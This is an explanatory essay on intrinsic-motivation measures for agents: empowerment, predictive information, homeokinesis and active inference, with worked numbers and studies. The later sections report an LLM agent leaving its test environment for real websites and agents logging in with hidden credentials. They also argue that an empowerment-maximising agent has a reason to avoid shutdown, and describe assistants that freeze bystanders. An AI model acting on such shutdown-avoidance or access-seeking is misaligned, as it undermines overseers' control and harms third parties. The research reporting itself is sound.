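Empowerment is easy to calculate in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has only one result. The sequence determines the reading, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the reading. This entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable readings.

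Klyubin and colleagues used a square grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and can sense its position. On an open grid it can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, and in general 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps. Walls reduce the number:

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
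| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

A greedy agent that starts in a corner will move along one wall and then away from it. Once it is far enough from the walls, every move leads to the same score, so it has no reason to prefer any of them.

An option adds less empowerment if its outcome is unreliable. If the two-sided button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, it gives only about 0.53 bits of empowerment. The agent reaches this maximum by pressing each side half of the time, because the button fails equally often in both directions.

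When failures are uneven, the best distribution is harder to guess. Suppose the "off" button for a lamp always works, but the "on" button works only half of the time and otherwise leaves the lamp dark. The standard way to find the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a distribution step by step:

1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting points also work, but no action may start at 0, because the algorithm can't raise a probability from 0.
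2. Score each action by how distinctive its results are. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of reading *s* under the current mixture of actions, the score is

$$d_a = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{p(s)}$$

3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the scores under the new probabilities, after recalculating them, to estimate the empowerment. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

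When both actions are equally likely, the lamp lights a quarter of the time. "Off" scores 0.415 and "on" scores 0.208, for an average of 0.311 bits. The first update raises the probability of "off" to 0.536 and the estimate to 0.317 bits. Further updates bring the probability closer to 0.6 and the estimate closer to 0.322 bits, where both actions have the same score and updating changes nothing.

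An agent may also have less empowerment because it doesn't know the state of the world. Suppose an engineer reverses the wiring of a reliable two-sided button on half the days. An agent has 1 bit of empowerment if it knows whether the wiring is reversed that day, but 0 if it doesn't, because each lamp is then equally likely to light whichever side it presses. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) distinguishes this general measure, which ignores the state of the world, from the context-dependent one that an agent needs to choose where to go.

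### Boxes, mazes and pendulums

In the first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. If the box couldn't move, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as low as 5.86 bits.

If the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. Two paths to the same cell could leave the box in different places, so the agent could produce about 220 distinguishable results instead of 61. Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula in both cases, without any term for boxes. A greedy agent close enough to the box would approach it if the box could be pushed and move away otherwise.

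They also calculated empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze. Over five steps it ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances to the rest of the maze. This is surprising because the calculation covers only the next few moves, while the average distance depends on the whole maze. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar relation in box-pushing worlds and random networks. Salge and colleagues point out that nobody knows how general the relation is, and that it can't hold if the world is different in kind just beyond the agent's horizon.

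Balancing a pole or a pendulum is a harder test because the agent has to keep acting. In 2011, Jung, Polani and Stone found that a controller driven by empowerment, with no instruction to balance anything, would swing a pendulum up and keep it upright, even when the motor needed several swings to get it there. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because a small push in either direction can lead to very different positions. The same method worked in simulations of bicycle riding and of a double pendulum with a motor at its middle joint. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (2013) also describes empowerment as a viable objective for pole balancing.

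Salge and colleagues used a greedy controller that chose among five possible accelerations at each step. It usually brought the pendulum upright, even though the pendulum passed through states of lower empowerment on the way. A greedy agent in a maze would stop at the nearest cell with higher empowerment than its neighbours, but the pendulum got past such points because it can't stop in place while it is moving.

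With a different time step or a stronger motor, the pendulum could swing back and forth indefinitely or stay at the bottom instead of balancing upright. If the motor is strong enough, the pendulum can reach all the important positions from the bottom, so there is less to gain by balancing at the top. The experiment supports the idea that empowerment can pick out states that engineers often choose as goals, but whether it does so depends on settings such as the time step and motor strength, which the engineer also chooses.

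### What the score depends on

An agent's empowerment depends on how many steps ahead it is measured. An agent in the middle of a locked room three cells wide has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field, because both can reach 5 cells. Over two steps, the field gives 3.70 bits and the room only 3.17. But if the horizon is too long, empowerment can stop distinguishing between places. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough steps could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because no place is better or worse than another for an all-powerful agent.

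Sensors affect the score just as strongly. When Klyubin and colleagues made the agent unable to see the pushable box, its empowerment became the same everywhere, even though it could still push the box. Empowerment would also be the same everywhere if a robot could sense every action it had ever taken, because any two sequences of actions would produce different readings. An engineer can make position matter to the score by giving a robot only a position sensor, and can make pushing matter by giving it a sensor for the box. Empowerment satisfies Oudeyer and Kaplan's condition that the formula should ignore what signals mean, but as with their other measures, the engineer can still build in a purpose by choosing the channels.

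When actions are continuous, a perfectly precise action and sensor could carry infinite information, since a single real number has infinitely many digits. The designer therefore has to assume some noise and a limit on the actions. For the pendulum, Salge and colleagues limited the motor's average power, and a different limit could change which of two positions had more empowerment.

The computation needed to measure empowerment also grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten steps. In a deterministic grid we can count the cells the agent can reach, but in a noisy world we need the probability of each result for each sequence. Anthony and colleagues reduced the work by keeping only the few sequences that contributed most, then extending those. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes later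 methods that use neural networks to approximate the mutual information. In all these methods the agent also needs a way to learn or estimate the effects of its actions, which is not part of the definition of empowerment.

Even an agent that calculated empowerment perfectly would sometimes fail to do what its designer wants. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal in a state with low empowerment. Suppose a robot's charger is at the end of a dead-end passage. From there the robot can only stay or go back, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, and it will leave for a more open place. It has a reason to visit the charger only if its horizon is long enough, and its model good enough, for it to predict that its battery will run out and its movements will stop having any effect.

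### Why empowerment is not a drive to explore

Salge and colleagues say they did not design empowerment to explore. An agent with a learning-progress reward goes where its predictions are improving. An agent driven by empowerment goes where it has many options, and once there, it can stay without learning anything else about its surroundings. They therefore see empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Curiosity could help a robot learn what its actions do, and empowerment could then help it decide where to be. Empowerment gives an agent a reason to avoid getting stuck, but this may lead it away from an unfamiliar passage.

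They divide the claims made for empowerment into three hypotheses, and consider none of them proven. The behavioural hypothesis holds that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. The organisms needn't calculate channel capacities to do this, just as an animal in pain can pull away from a fire without working out how burns affect its chances of survival. One way to test the hypothesis is to see whether empowerment predicts what animals do, and researchers have since made such comparisons with people playing video games.

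According to the evolutionary hypothesis, evolution tends to increase an organism's empowerment by fitting its sensors and actuators to each other. If a fish lives in permanent darkness, its eyes use energy but register none of the effects of its actions, so selection for empowerment, with a penalty for each sensor, would remove them. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggested that empowerment could identify the preferred direction of such evolution.

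They had tested part of this idea on a simulated agent in a world where a substance was most concentrated at the centre. A search arranged the agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment over four steps, with a small penalty for each sensor. Near the centre, the sensors clustered to locate it in two dimensions. Far away, their arrangement detected only the centre's direction. These designs are sensible, but the search had selected them for empowerment. A rise in empowerment among agents that evolved for some other purpose would be better evidence for the hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues propose testing for it.

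Klyubin and colleagues also give an example against equating empowerment with fitness. If a creature in a dark place could produce a flash that it could see, selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful to it.

According to the AI hypothesis, empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of tasks, even though it refers to none of them. The pendulum is the clearest support for this, but its designer happens to want a state with many possible futures. Other tasks can easily have goals with few possible futures, such as reaching the charger in the dead end.

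### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

By 2025, researchers were using a related quantity to assess language models that browse websites and operate software. Engineers usually test such agents on tasks with known answers, which are expensive to write and cover only the goals someone thought of. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) proposed measuring how strongly an agent's actions determine the state it ends up in, without using the goals in the calculation.

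They measure effective empowerment, the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy and *s*\* is a future state, chosen at a random delay, with short delays more likely than long ones. The formula has no "max", so it measures the influence the agent exerts with its actual policy rather than its capacity. An agent that always pressed the left side of the button would score 0. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent many different goals while they collect data. A capable agent will then take different actions in the same state, depending on its goal, and reach different places. If goals are spread evenly over the possible states, an agent that steers well should reach more of its goals, so they expected effective empowerment to rise with average task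 performance.

The measure is hard to calculate from text because different strings can describe the same state. A program that counts distinct strings would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. The team's method, EELMA, converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then trains two networks together. One processes the current observation, with or without the action, and the other processes a future observation. Comparing their outputs shows how well the future observation fits the present in each case. If knowing the action makes the future observation much easier to identify, the action carried a lot of information about it.

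The researchers tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. With states described in varied natural language, EELMA's typical error in the grid world was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for direct counting. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason in words before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell.

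The results were less consistent in more realistic settings. On WebArena, a set of websites modelled on real ones, the team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model, all of which had successors by the time the paper appeared at a 2026 conference. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, where agents also had to reason about prices. When the team pooled the results, the correlation was only 0.39. Simple measures of variety in the agents' behaviour correlated even more weakly with performance, at −0.04 to 0.16.

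Some high scores came from influence that wasn't useful. The Qwen model left the test environment for real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts at the Reddit tasks, which gave it many new states to reach but didn't help with the tasks. In a customer-service test about retail orders, the smallest model had the highest score because it invented many invalid commands and received different error messages for them. An error message counts towards mutual information like any other result, provided that it depends on the action. The measure can be calculated without goals because it doesn't depend on what results mean, but for the same reason it can't distinguish useful control from varied failures.

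Song and colleagues got their most suggestive result by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hiding the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects an error in the estimate. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames alone, perhaps because a username is no use without the password. The score was higher when the agent gained access to new options, even though nobody had labelled logging in as important. A monitor based on this measure might therefore detect other ways of gaining access that its designers hadn't listed.

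### Whose empowerment the agent maximises

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though the formula has no term for survival. Klyubin and colleagues explain that if a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect from then on, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues describe this as a natural drive for "death aversion". The same reasoning applies to an off switch if the agent's model includes the switch and its horizon reaches far enough, because shutdown also reduces empowerment to 0, the lowest possible score.

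The result changes if the actions and sensor readings in the formula belong to someone else. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment tries to give that person more influence over what happens, without having to know what the person wants. For example, it might clear boxes from several paths instead of guessing which one the person will take. Shutdown then has no special score. The person might lose some useful help if the assistant were switched off, but would also lose an option if the assistant disabled its off switch. Which effect is larger depends on the situation and the horizon.

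Du and colleagues proposed this kind of assistance in 2020, and Myers and colleagues later replaced capacity with effective empowerment because it is easier to learn. Most of this work used grid worlds and simple games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as someone programs. Such assistants often write a long passage that starts well and then makes a decision the programmer wouldn't have made. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make.

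Their method, Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text after the cut, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

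The method is connected to empowerment because a predictable action carries little information. If anyone would write the same next line, we learn little from it about where the program will go. The unpredictability of the programmer's next token therefore sets an upper limit on its mutual information with the later text. But a token can be unpredictable without mattering much. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. The method leaves such choices to the programmer along with the important ones, and Ellis and colleagues describe their estimate as rough.

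They first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, in place of the programmer. The success rate was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant that had learned to imitate passages of code without this stopping rule. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistant had learned to predict the same model it later helped. However, the success rate was also highest with Empower when a Llama model took the programmer's place.

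In a study with 18 human programmers, 78 per cent preferred Empower to an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (*p* = 0.015):

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

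People may have preferred Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. The study can't separate that effect from any benefit of stopping at the right moment, because the other assistant also made longer suggestions. The simulated tests did include assistants with shorter suggestions, and Empower had a higher success rate than those too.

Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a "general power-seeking agent", but consider their own approach free of this risk because it empowers the human. An assistant that serves one person can still create conflict with other people. Salge and colleagues report the same kind of conflict in earlier work by Capdepuy, in which several agents each maximised their own empowerment. In some environments they all did well, while in others one could gain only at another's expense.

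Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in grids of 25 cells with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant could move boxes that blocked their paths. Yang and colleagues trained one version to increase the user's effective empowerment over three steps and another to help the user reach the goal it inferred. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its own effective empowerment, added up over the run, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

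| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates measure how often a bystander lost influence, but not how much. The worst results came from the assistant that inferred the user's goal, not the one that maximised the user's empowerment. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way of reaching that goal. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had less reason to freeze the bystander because it had already accounted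 for this movement.

The assistants reduced the bystander's influence in several ways. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Others built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there, because moving the box did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment because the bystander's influence is compared with what it would have alongside a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing by being left in the corner.

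Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the definition of empowerment doesn't determine whether that weighting is right.

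## Predictive information and active inference

Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future sensor readings, and Nihat Ay and colleagues proposed it as a drive for robots in 2008. It depends on what the agent's sensors actually pick up, whereas empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can stand still in an open space and keep a high empowerment score. Ay and colleagues began with rules that adjust a robot's controller directly, a little at each time step, rather than with a reward signal. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also has no separate reward signal and treats choosing an action as a kind of inference.

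### Homeokinesis

Homeostasis can explain why a cold animal looks for shelter, but a robot driven only by homeostasis has no reason to act once its internal conditions are in balance. Ralf Der, who later worked with Ay, wanted a principle that would keep a robot active without giving it a goal. *Homeokinesis* presents this principle as the dynamical counterpart of homeostasis and describes it as completely unspecific but able to produce behaviour that looks goal-directed.

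Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, gives a robot two neural networks. The controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a self-model predicts what the robot will sense next. Both networks change to reduce what Der calls the time-loop error. To find this error, the robot runs the self-model backwards from its latest sensor reading to estimate the previous one, then compares that estimate with the actual reading.

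With a single sensor, the time-loop error is roughly the prediction error divided by *L*, the factor by which a small change in one reading changes the next. If the prediction is wrong by 0.1, the time-loop error is 0.2 when *L* is 0.5 and 0.05 when *L* is 2. The robot can therefore reduce the time-loop error by predicting better or by becoming more sensitive to small changes. A robot that only had to predict well could stand facing a white wall. Its readings there would hardly respond to anything, so *L* would be small and the time-loop error could still be large.

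*Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* (Der and Martius, 2016) describes the time-loop error as a balance between high predictability and high sensitivity. Predictive information reflects a similar balance but is measured in bits.

### Varied but predictable readings

The full definition of predictive information covers a robot's whole past and future, which is usually impossible to calculate. Researchers therefore tend to use two successive readings:

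$$I = H(\text{next}) - H(\text{next}\,|\,\text{current})$$

The first term is large when the readings vary a lot. The second is small when each reading makes the next one easy to predict. Take a robot whose sensor can be in four states, and let the probabilities be the shares of time it spends in each:

| Behaviour | Entropy of the next reading | Uncertainty left once the current reading is known | Predictive information |
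|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Jumps to any state at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Cycles evenly through all four | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Cycles, but stays put one time in ten | 2 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.53 bits |

A robot that maximizes predictive information thus avoids both the white wall and the television static. But the robot that cycles perfectly can keep the maximum score forever, even after it has nothing left to learn. A drive for learning progress would stop rewarding the cycle once the robot's predictions stopped improving.

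The formula doesn't include actions either. If a motionless robot faces a lamp that cycles evenly through four colours, its camera readings also have 2 bits of predictive information. The measure is more informative when the readings depend on the robot's own movements. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) tested it on chains of physically connected robots, each with its own controller and no way to communicate. Increasing each wheel's predictive information separately made the robots' movements more coordinated, probably because a wheel that pushes against its neighbours can't vary its speed much without becoming unpredictable.

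### Changing the controller step by step

In *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, Georg Martius, Der and Ay turned the measure into a rule for adjusting a robot's controller while it moves. The robot learns to predict its next readings from its current readings and motor commands. Over a short window of time, it compares the readings it gets with those its model would have predicted from the start of the window. The differences show how strongly the robot's movements amplify small disturbances. The rule then changes each of the controller's parameters θ in the direction that increases the predictive information *I* over that window:

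$$\Delta\theta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial\theta}$$

ε sets the size of the step. In deriving the rule, Martius and colleagues dropped the part of *I* that measures prediction noise, on the assumption that the controller doesn't affect it. In practice, then, the rule only pushes towards more variety. It leaves predictability to the simplicity of the controllers, which typically produce predictable movements.

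Their smallest example is a single neuron whose output becomes the next sensor reading, apart from a little noise:

$$s_t = \tanh(C\,s_{t-1} + h)$$

The tanh function is steep in the middle and flattens towards −1 and 1. If *C* is slightly above 1 and the bias *h* is near 0, the neuron has two resting values, one positive and one negative. Over the shortest useful window, its predictive information is ½ log₂(1 + *L*²) bits, where *L* is again the factor by which a small change in one reading changes the next.

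Suppose *C* stays at 1.2 and *h* starts at 0, with the neuron resting at about 0.66, where *L* is 0.68 and the predictive information is 0.27 bits. The rule lowers *h* as long as the reading is positive, which moves the neuron towards the steep part of the curve. If *h* changes slowly, *L* rises to 1 and the predictive information to 0.5 bits. At that point the positive resting value disappears, the neuron jumps to the negative one, and the predictive information falls to about 0.19 bits. The reading is now negative, so the rule raises *h* until the neuron jumps back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

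This constant change depends on the short window. Over a window long enough for noise to carry the neuron back and forth many times, predictive information would be highest with *h* at 0, and the same kind of rule would stop changing *h* there. Martius and colleagues want the robot to keep changing, so they call the process "exploration dynamics" and avoid the word "learning", since "actually nothing is learnt". With one neuron, the rule differs only in speed from the one Der had derived from homeokinesis.

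The exploration also uses no random number generator, because the robot's recent readings determine every change to its controller. Martius and colleagues argue that this confines the search to movements that suit the robot's body. In a simulated humanoid, the rule produced a wide variety of movements that depended on its body and surroundings.

### Adding predictive information to a task reward

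Martius and colleagues expected that exploration of this kind could make reinforcement learning much faster. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tried the simplest way to combine the two, which is to add predictive information to the reward for a task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,I$$

The weight β was a fixed percentage of the largest possible task reward. In the hardest of three experiments, a simulated six-legged robot started in the middle of a walled trap. If it was outside the trap at the end of a 25-second attempt, its task reward was its distance from the trap. Otherwise it received no task reward. The controller had 156 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of walking. The learning algorithm tried each random change to these parameters in both directions and moved them towards whichever version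 earned more reward.

High walls make this very slow, because almost no random change gets the robot out, so nearly every version earns zero. Calculating the predictive information of all the joints together would have taken too long, so Zahedi and colleagues added up estimates for 20 randomly chosen pairs. They ran each setting 30 times and counted how many updates the robot needed before it reliably ended up 5 metres outside the trap:

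| Height of walls | Task reward only | With predictive information at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 updates | 250 updates |
| 10 cm | 1,100 updates | 350 updates |
| 20 cm | about 5,000 updates | about 1,000 updates |

By the end of training, however, the robots with the extra reward did no better than the others, and in some settings they did worse. A likely reason is that the weight on the extra reward stayed the same, so a robot that had already learned to escape was still rewarded for varied movements that didn't take it any further. Zahedi and colleagues had kept the weight constant because they wanted a motivation that never fades, but the results led them to suggest reducing it over time.

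The other two experiments were less encouraging. When the team gave a six-legged robot a controller well suited to walking and a reward for the distance it covered, predictive information made no noticeable difference. They also tested predictive information on a cart that had to swing a pole upright and balance it. Empowerment tends to favour an upright pole, but predictive information works against keeping it there, because a balanced pole always gives the same reading. Giving predictive information a small weight seemed to speed up early learning, but not significantly.

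It is also unclear how much the "predictive" half of the measure contributed. When Zahedi and colleagues rewarded entropy alone, which measures variety but not predictability, the trapped robot did about as well as with predictive information, and the cart did better. Any reward for trying different movements may help an agent find a task reward that is zero almost everywhere.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, multiplied the two rewards instead of adding them:

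$$r = r_{\text{task}}^{\,\xi}\cdot r_{\text{info}}^{\,1-\xi}$$

When the scores for speed and predictive information are multiplied, an agent can't make up for a near-zero score on one by doing well on the other. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ is 0.75, speed is raised to the power 0.75 and predictive information to the power 0.25. A lopsided gait that scores 0.8 for speed and 0.1 for predictive information then gets 0.48 overall, while a coordinated gait that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.7.

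They tested this on another simulated six-legged robot, with 24 controllable joint movements and legs of different lengths and weights. With a reward for speed alone, more than half of the 30 training runs made no significant progress, although some did well. With ξ at 0.75, the robots reached the highest speeds on average. Montúfar and colleagues think that the product smooths out poor solutions in which the learning algorithm would otherwise get stuck. But they stopped every run after the same amount of computation, when robots with some settings were still improving, so the experiment can't rule out that the product lowers performance in the long run. They also changed the learning algorithm, so multiplication may not fully explain the improvement. Schossau and colleagues multiplied the rewards in an evolutionary simulation and found no substantial benefit.

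Zahedi and colleagues define an intrinsic reward function as one that is independent of any task and uses only what the agent's controller can access: its sensor readings, its motor signals and its own state. An extrinsic one serves a task and may use anything in the world, such as the robot's true distance from the trap. The access condition resembles what Oudeyer and Kaplan call internal, so only task-independence can separate intrinsic rewards from other internal ones. But a reward for a full battery could meet both conditions, because a full battery helps with almost any task and the controller can read the gauge. Oudeyer and Kaplan exclude this reward because it depends on what the gauge measures.

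### Expected free energy

Active inference is part of a larger theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that living things persist by avoiding states that would be surprising for them. Here the surprise of a sensor reading is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's model of the world. A reading with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits.

The exact surprise and the ideal beliefs are often too hard to calculate. The agent therefore reduces variational free energy, which is the surprise plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its approximate beliefs and the ideal ones. Variational free energy applies only to readings the agent already has. To choose an action, the agent uses expected free energy, which scores readings it hasn't had yet.

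In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Martin Biehl and colleagues separate out its parts. They note that papers on active inference don't all include the same ones. With all three, and with the signs set so that lower is better, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions *a* is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{H(S|E)}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{I(S;\Theta|a)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(S|a)\,\|\,p_d(S)\bigr]}_{\text{distance from preferred outcomes}}$$

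*S* stands for future sensor readings and *E* for future states of the environment, which the agent may not be able to observe directly. Θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works. All probabilities are the agent's own predictions for the actions in question.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the readings that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the environment. It is high in fog, for example, where the same scene can produce many different images. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about Θ from its readings. The last term compares the agent's predicted readings, *q*, with a distribution *p*_d that gives high probability to the readings it prefers.

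Suppose a robot must choose between two chargers. It knows that the first works nine times in ten. It has never tried the second, and thinks that charger is equally likely to work always or never. The robot's preferred distribution gives "charging" a probability of 0.9. A second version of the robot has a milder preference, with a probability of 0.6.

| | Known charger | Untried charger |
|---|---|---|
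| Ambiguity | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Distance, strong preference | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |
| **Expected free energy, strong preference** | **0.47 bits** | **0.74 bits** |
| Distance, mild preference | 0.33 bits | 0.03 bits |
| **Expected free energy, mild preference** | **0.80 bits** | **0.03 bits** |

The untried charger has an ambiguity of 1 bit because knowing that the robot is at the charger doesn't reveal whether it will work. One visit would show whether it works, so the information gain cancels the ambiguity. The robot with the strong preference goes to the known charger, and the robot with the mild preference goes to the untried one to find out whether it works.

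The known charger has a distance of 0.33 bits under the mild preference because it works more often than the preferred 60 per cent. This looks like a mistake, since a robot that wants to charge shouldn't object to a charger for working too well. But the oddity disappears when we rearrange the formula. The distance from preferred outcomes equals −*H*(*S*|*a*) minus the expected value of log *p*_d(*S*). Adding the ambiguity to −*H*(*S*|*a*) gives a negative mutual information, so that

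$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_d(S)\bigr] - I(S;E|a) - I(S;\Theta|a)$$

The first term is an ordinary expected reward with its sign reversed, where the reward for a reading is the logarithm of its preferred probability. For the robot with the strong preference, the reward is −0.15 for charging and −3.32 for failing to charge. The other two terms are bonuses, one for readings that reveal the state of the environment and one for readings that reveal how it works. If the agent already knows everything relevant about both, the bonuses are zero, and minimising expected free energy means choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

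When some uncertainty remains, the size of the rewards matters in active inference. Multiplying every reward by ten gives preferences ten times as much weight relative to information, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it doesn't change which policy is best. A designer who turns a list of rewards into a preferred distribution therefore has to decide how strong the preferences are, and so how curious the agent will be.

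### The dark room

Critics ask why, if living things try to avoid surprise, they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Once an animal has learned that the room stays that way, it can predict everything it will sense there. The same problem arises with familiarity motivation.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model an animal already has, so only an animal adapted to dark rooms would be content to stay in one. An animal that evolved to forage expects to eat, stay warm and move about. Being hungry in the dark would greatly surprise it, even if it could predict the darkness from one moment to the next.

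This reply relies on the agent's preferred distribution over outcomes, as the formula for expected free energy shows. In a thoroughly familiar dark room, both ambiguity and information gain are zero. If the preferred distribution gives darkness a probability of one in a hundred, the distance from preferred outcomes is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has a strong reason to leave. Without the preferred distribution, it has a reason to leave only while there is something to learn elsewhere. Once it has learned everything it can, expected free energy is zero in the dark room and at least zero everywhere else, so the agent would have no reason to leave again.

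The reply therefore works if the agent has suitable preferences, but it doesn't explain where they come from. Evolution could supply them in an animal, but a robot's designer has to choose them, much as the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent chooses its rewards. We can also explain almost any behaviour afterwards by supposing that the agent preferred its results, so the theory makes testable predictions only if we can identify the preferences in some other way.

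A robot that seeks predictive information avoids the dark room without needing any preferences, because sensor readings that never change have no entropy and so carry no predictive information. But this drive also gives the robot no reason to look for food.

### Motivation as a function of beliefs

Friston and his colleagues have described expected free energy as having the same form as variational free energy, or as following from it, which suggests that active inference requires this particular score. Biehl and colleagues disagree, and could not find a model of the world from which standard inference would directly produce active inference. The published method needs an extra step, after which the quantity it minimises is no longer strictly a variational free energy.

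They separate the procedure into three steps. First the agent updates its beliefs. For each sequence of actions it might take, these beliefs give the probabilities of future readings, the states of the environment and the unknown facts about how the world works. Next, a function *M* assigns a number to each sequence on the basis of these beliefs. Finally, the agent chooses a sequence at random, with probabilities that favour higher numbers:

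$$p(a) \propto e^{\gamma M(\text{beliefs},\,a)}$$

A larger γ makes the choice less random. If *M* is minus the expected free energy, the robot with the strong preference picks the known charger 57 per cent of the time when γ is 1 and 94 per cent of the time when γ is 10.

In this scheme, an intrinsic motivation is the function *M*. Biehl and colleagues show that several of them need much the same beliefs, so a designer could replace one with another and leave the rest of the agent as it is:

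| Motivation | What *M* measures for a sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy without preferences | Information gain minus ambiguity |
| Knowledge seeking | Information gain alone |
| Empowerment | The channel capacity the agent expects to have after those actions |
| Predictive information | Mutual information between the next few readings and the few after them |

This is a result about formulas, so it doesn't show that the new agents would behave sensibly. Putting a drive into this scheme can also change the drive. For the robot that cycles through four sensor states, the earlier calculation of predictive information used the share of time the robot spent in each state, whereas this scheme uses what the robot believes before it acts. If the robot knows its current state and exactly what its actions will do, it is certain of every future reading and has no uncertainty to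 reduce, so its predictive information is 0 bits instead of 2. If it doesn't know which of the four states it is in, the score is 2 bits again.

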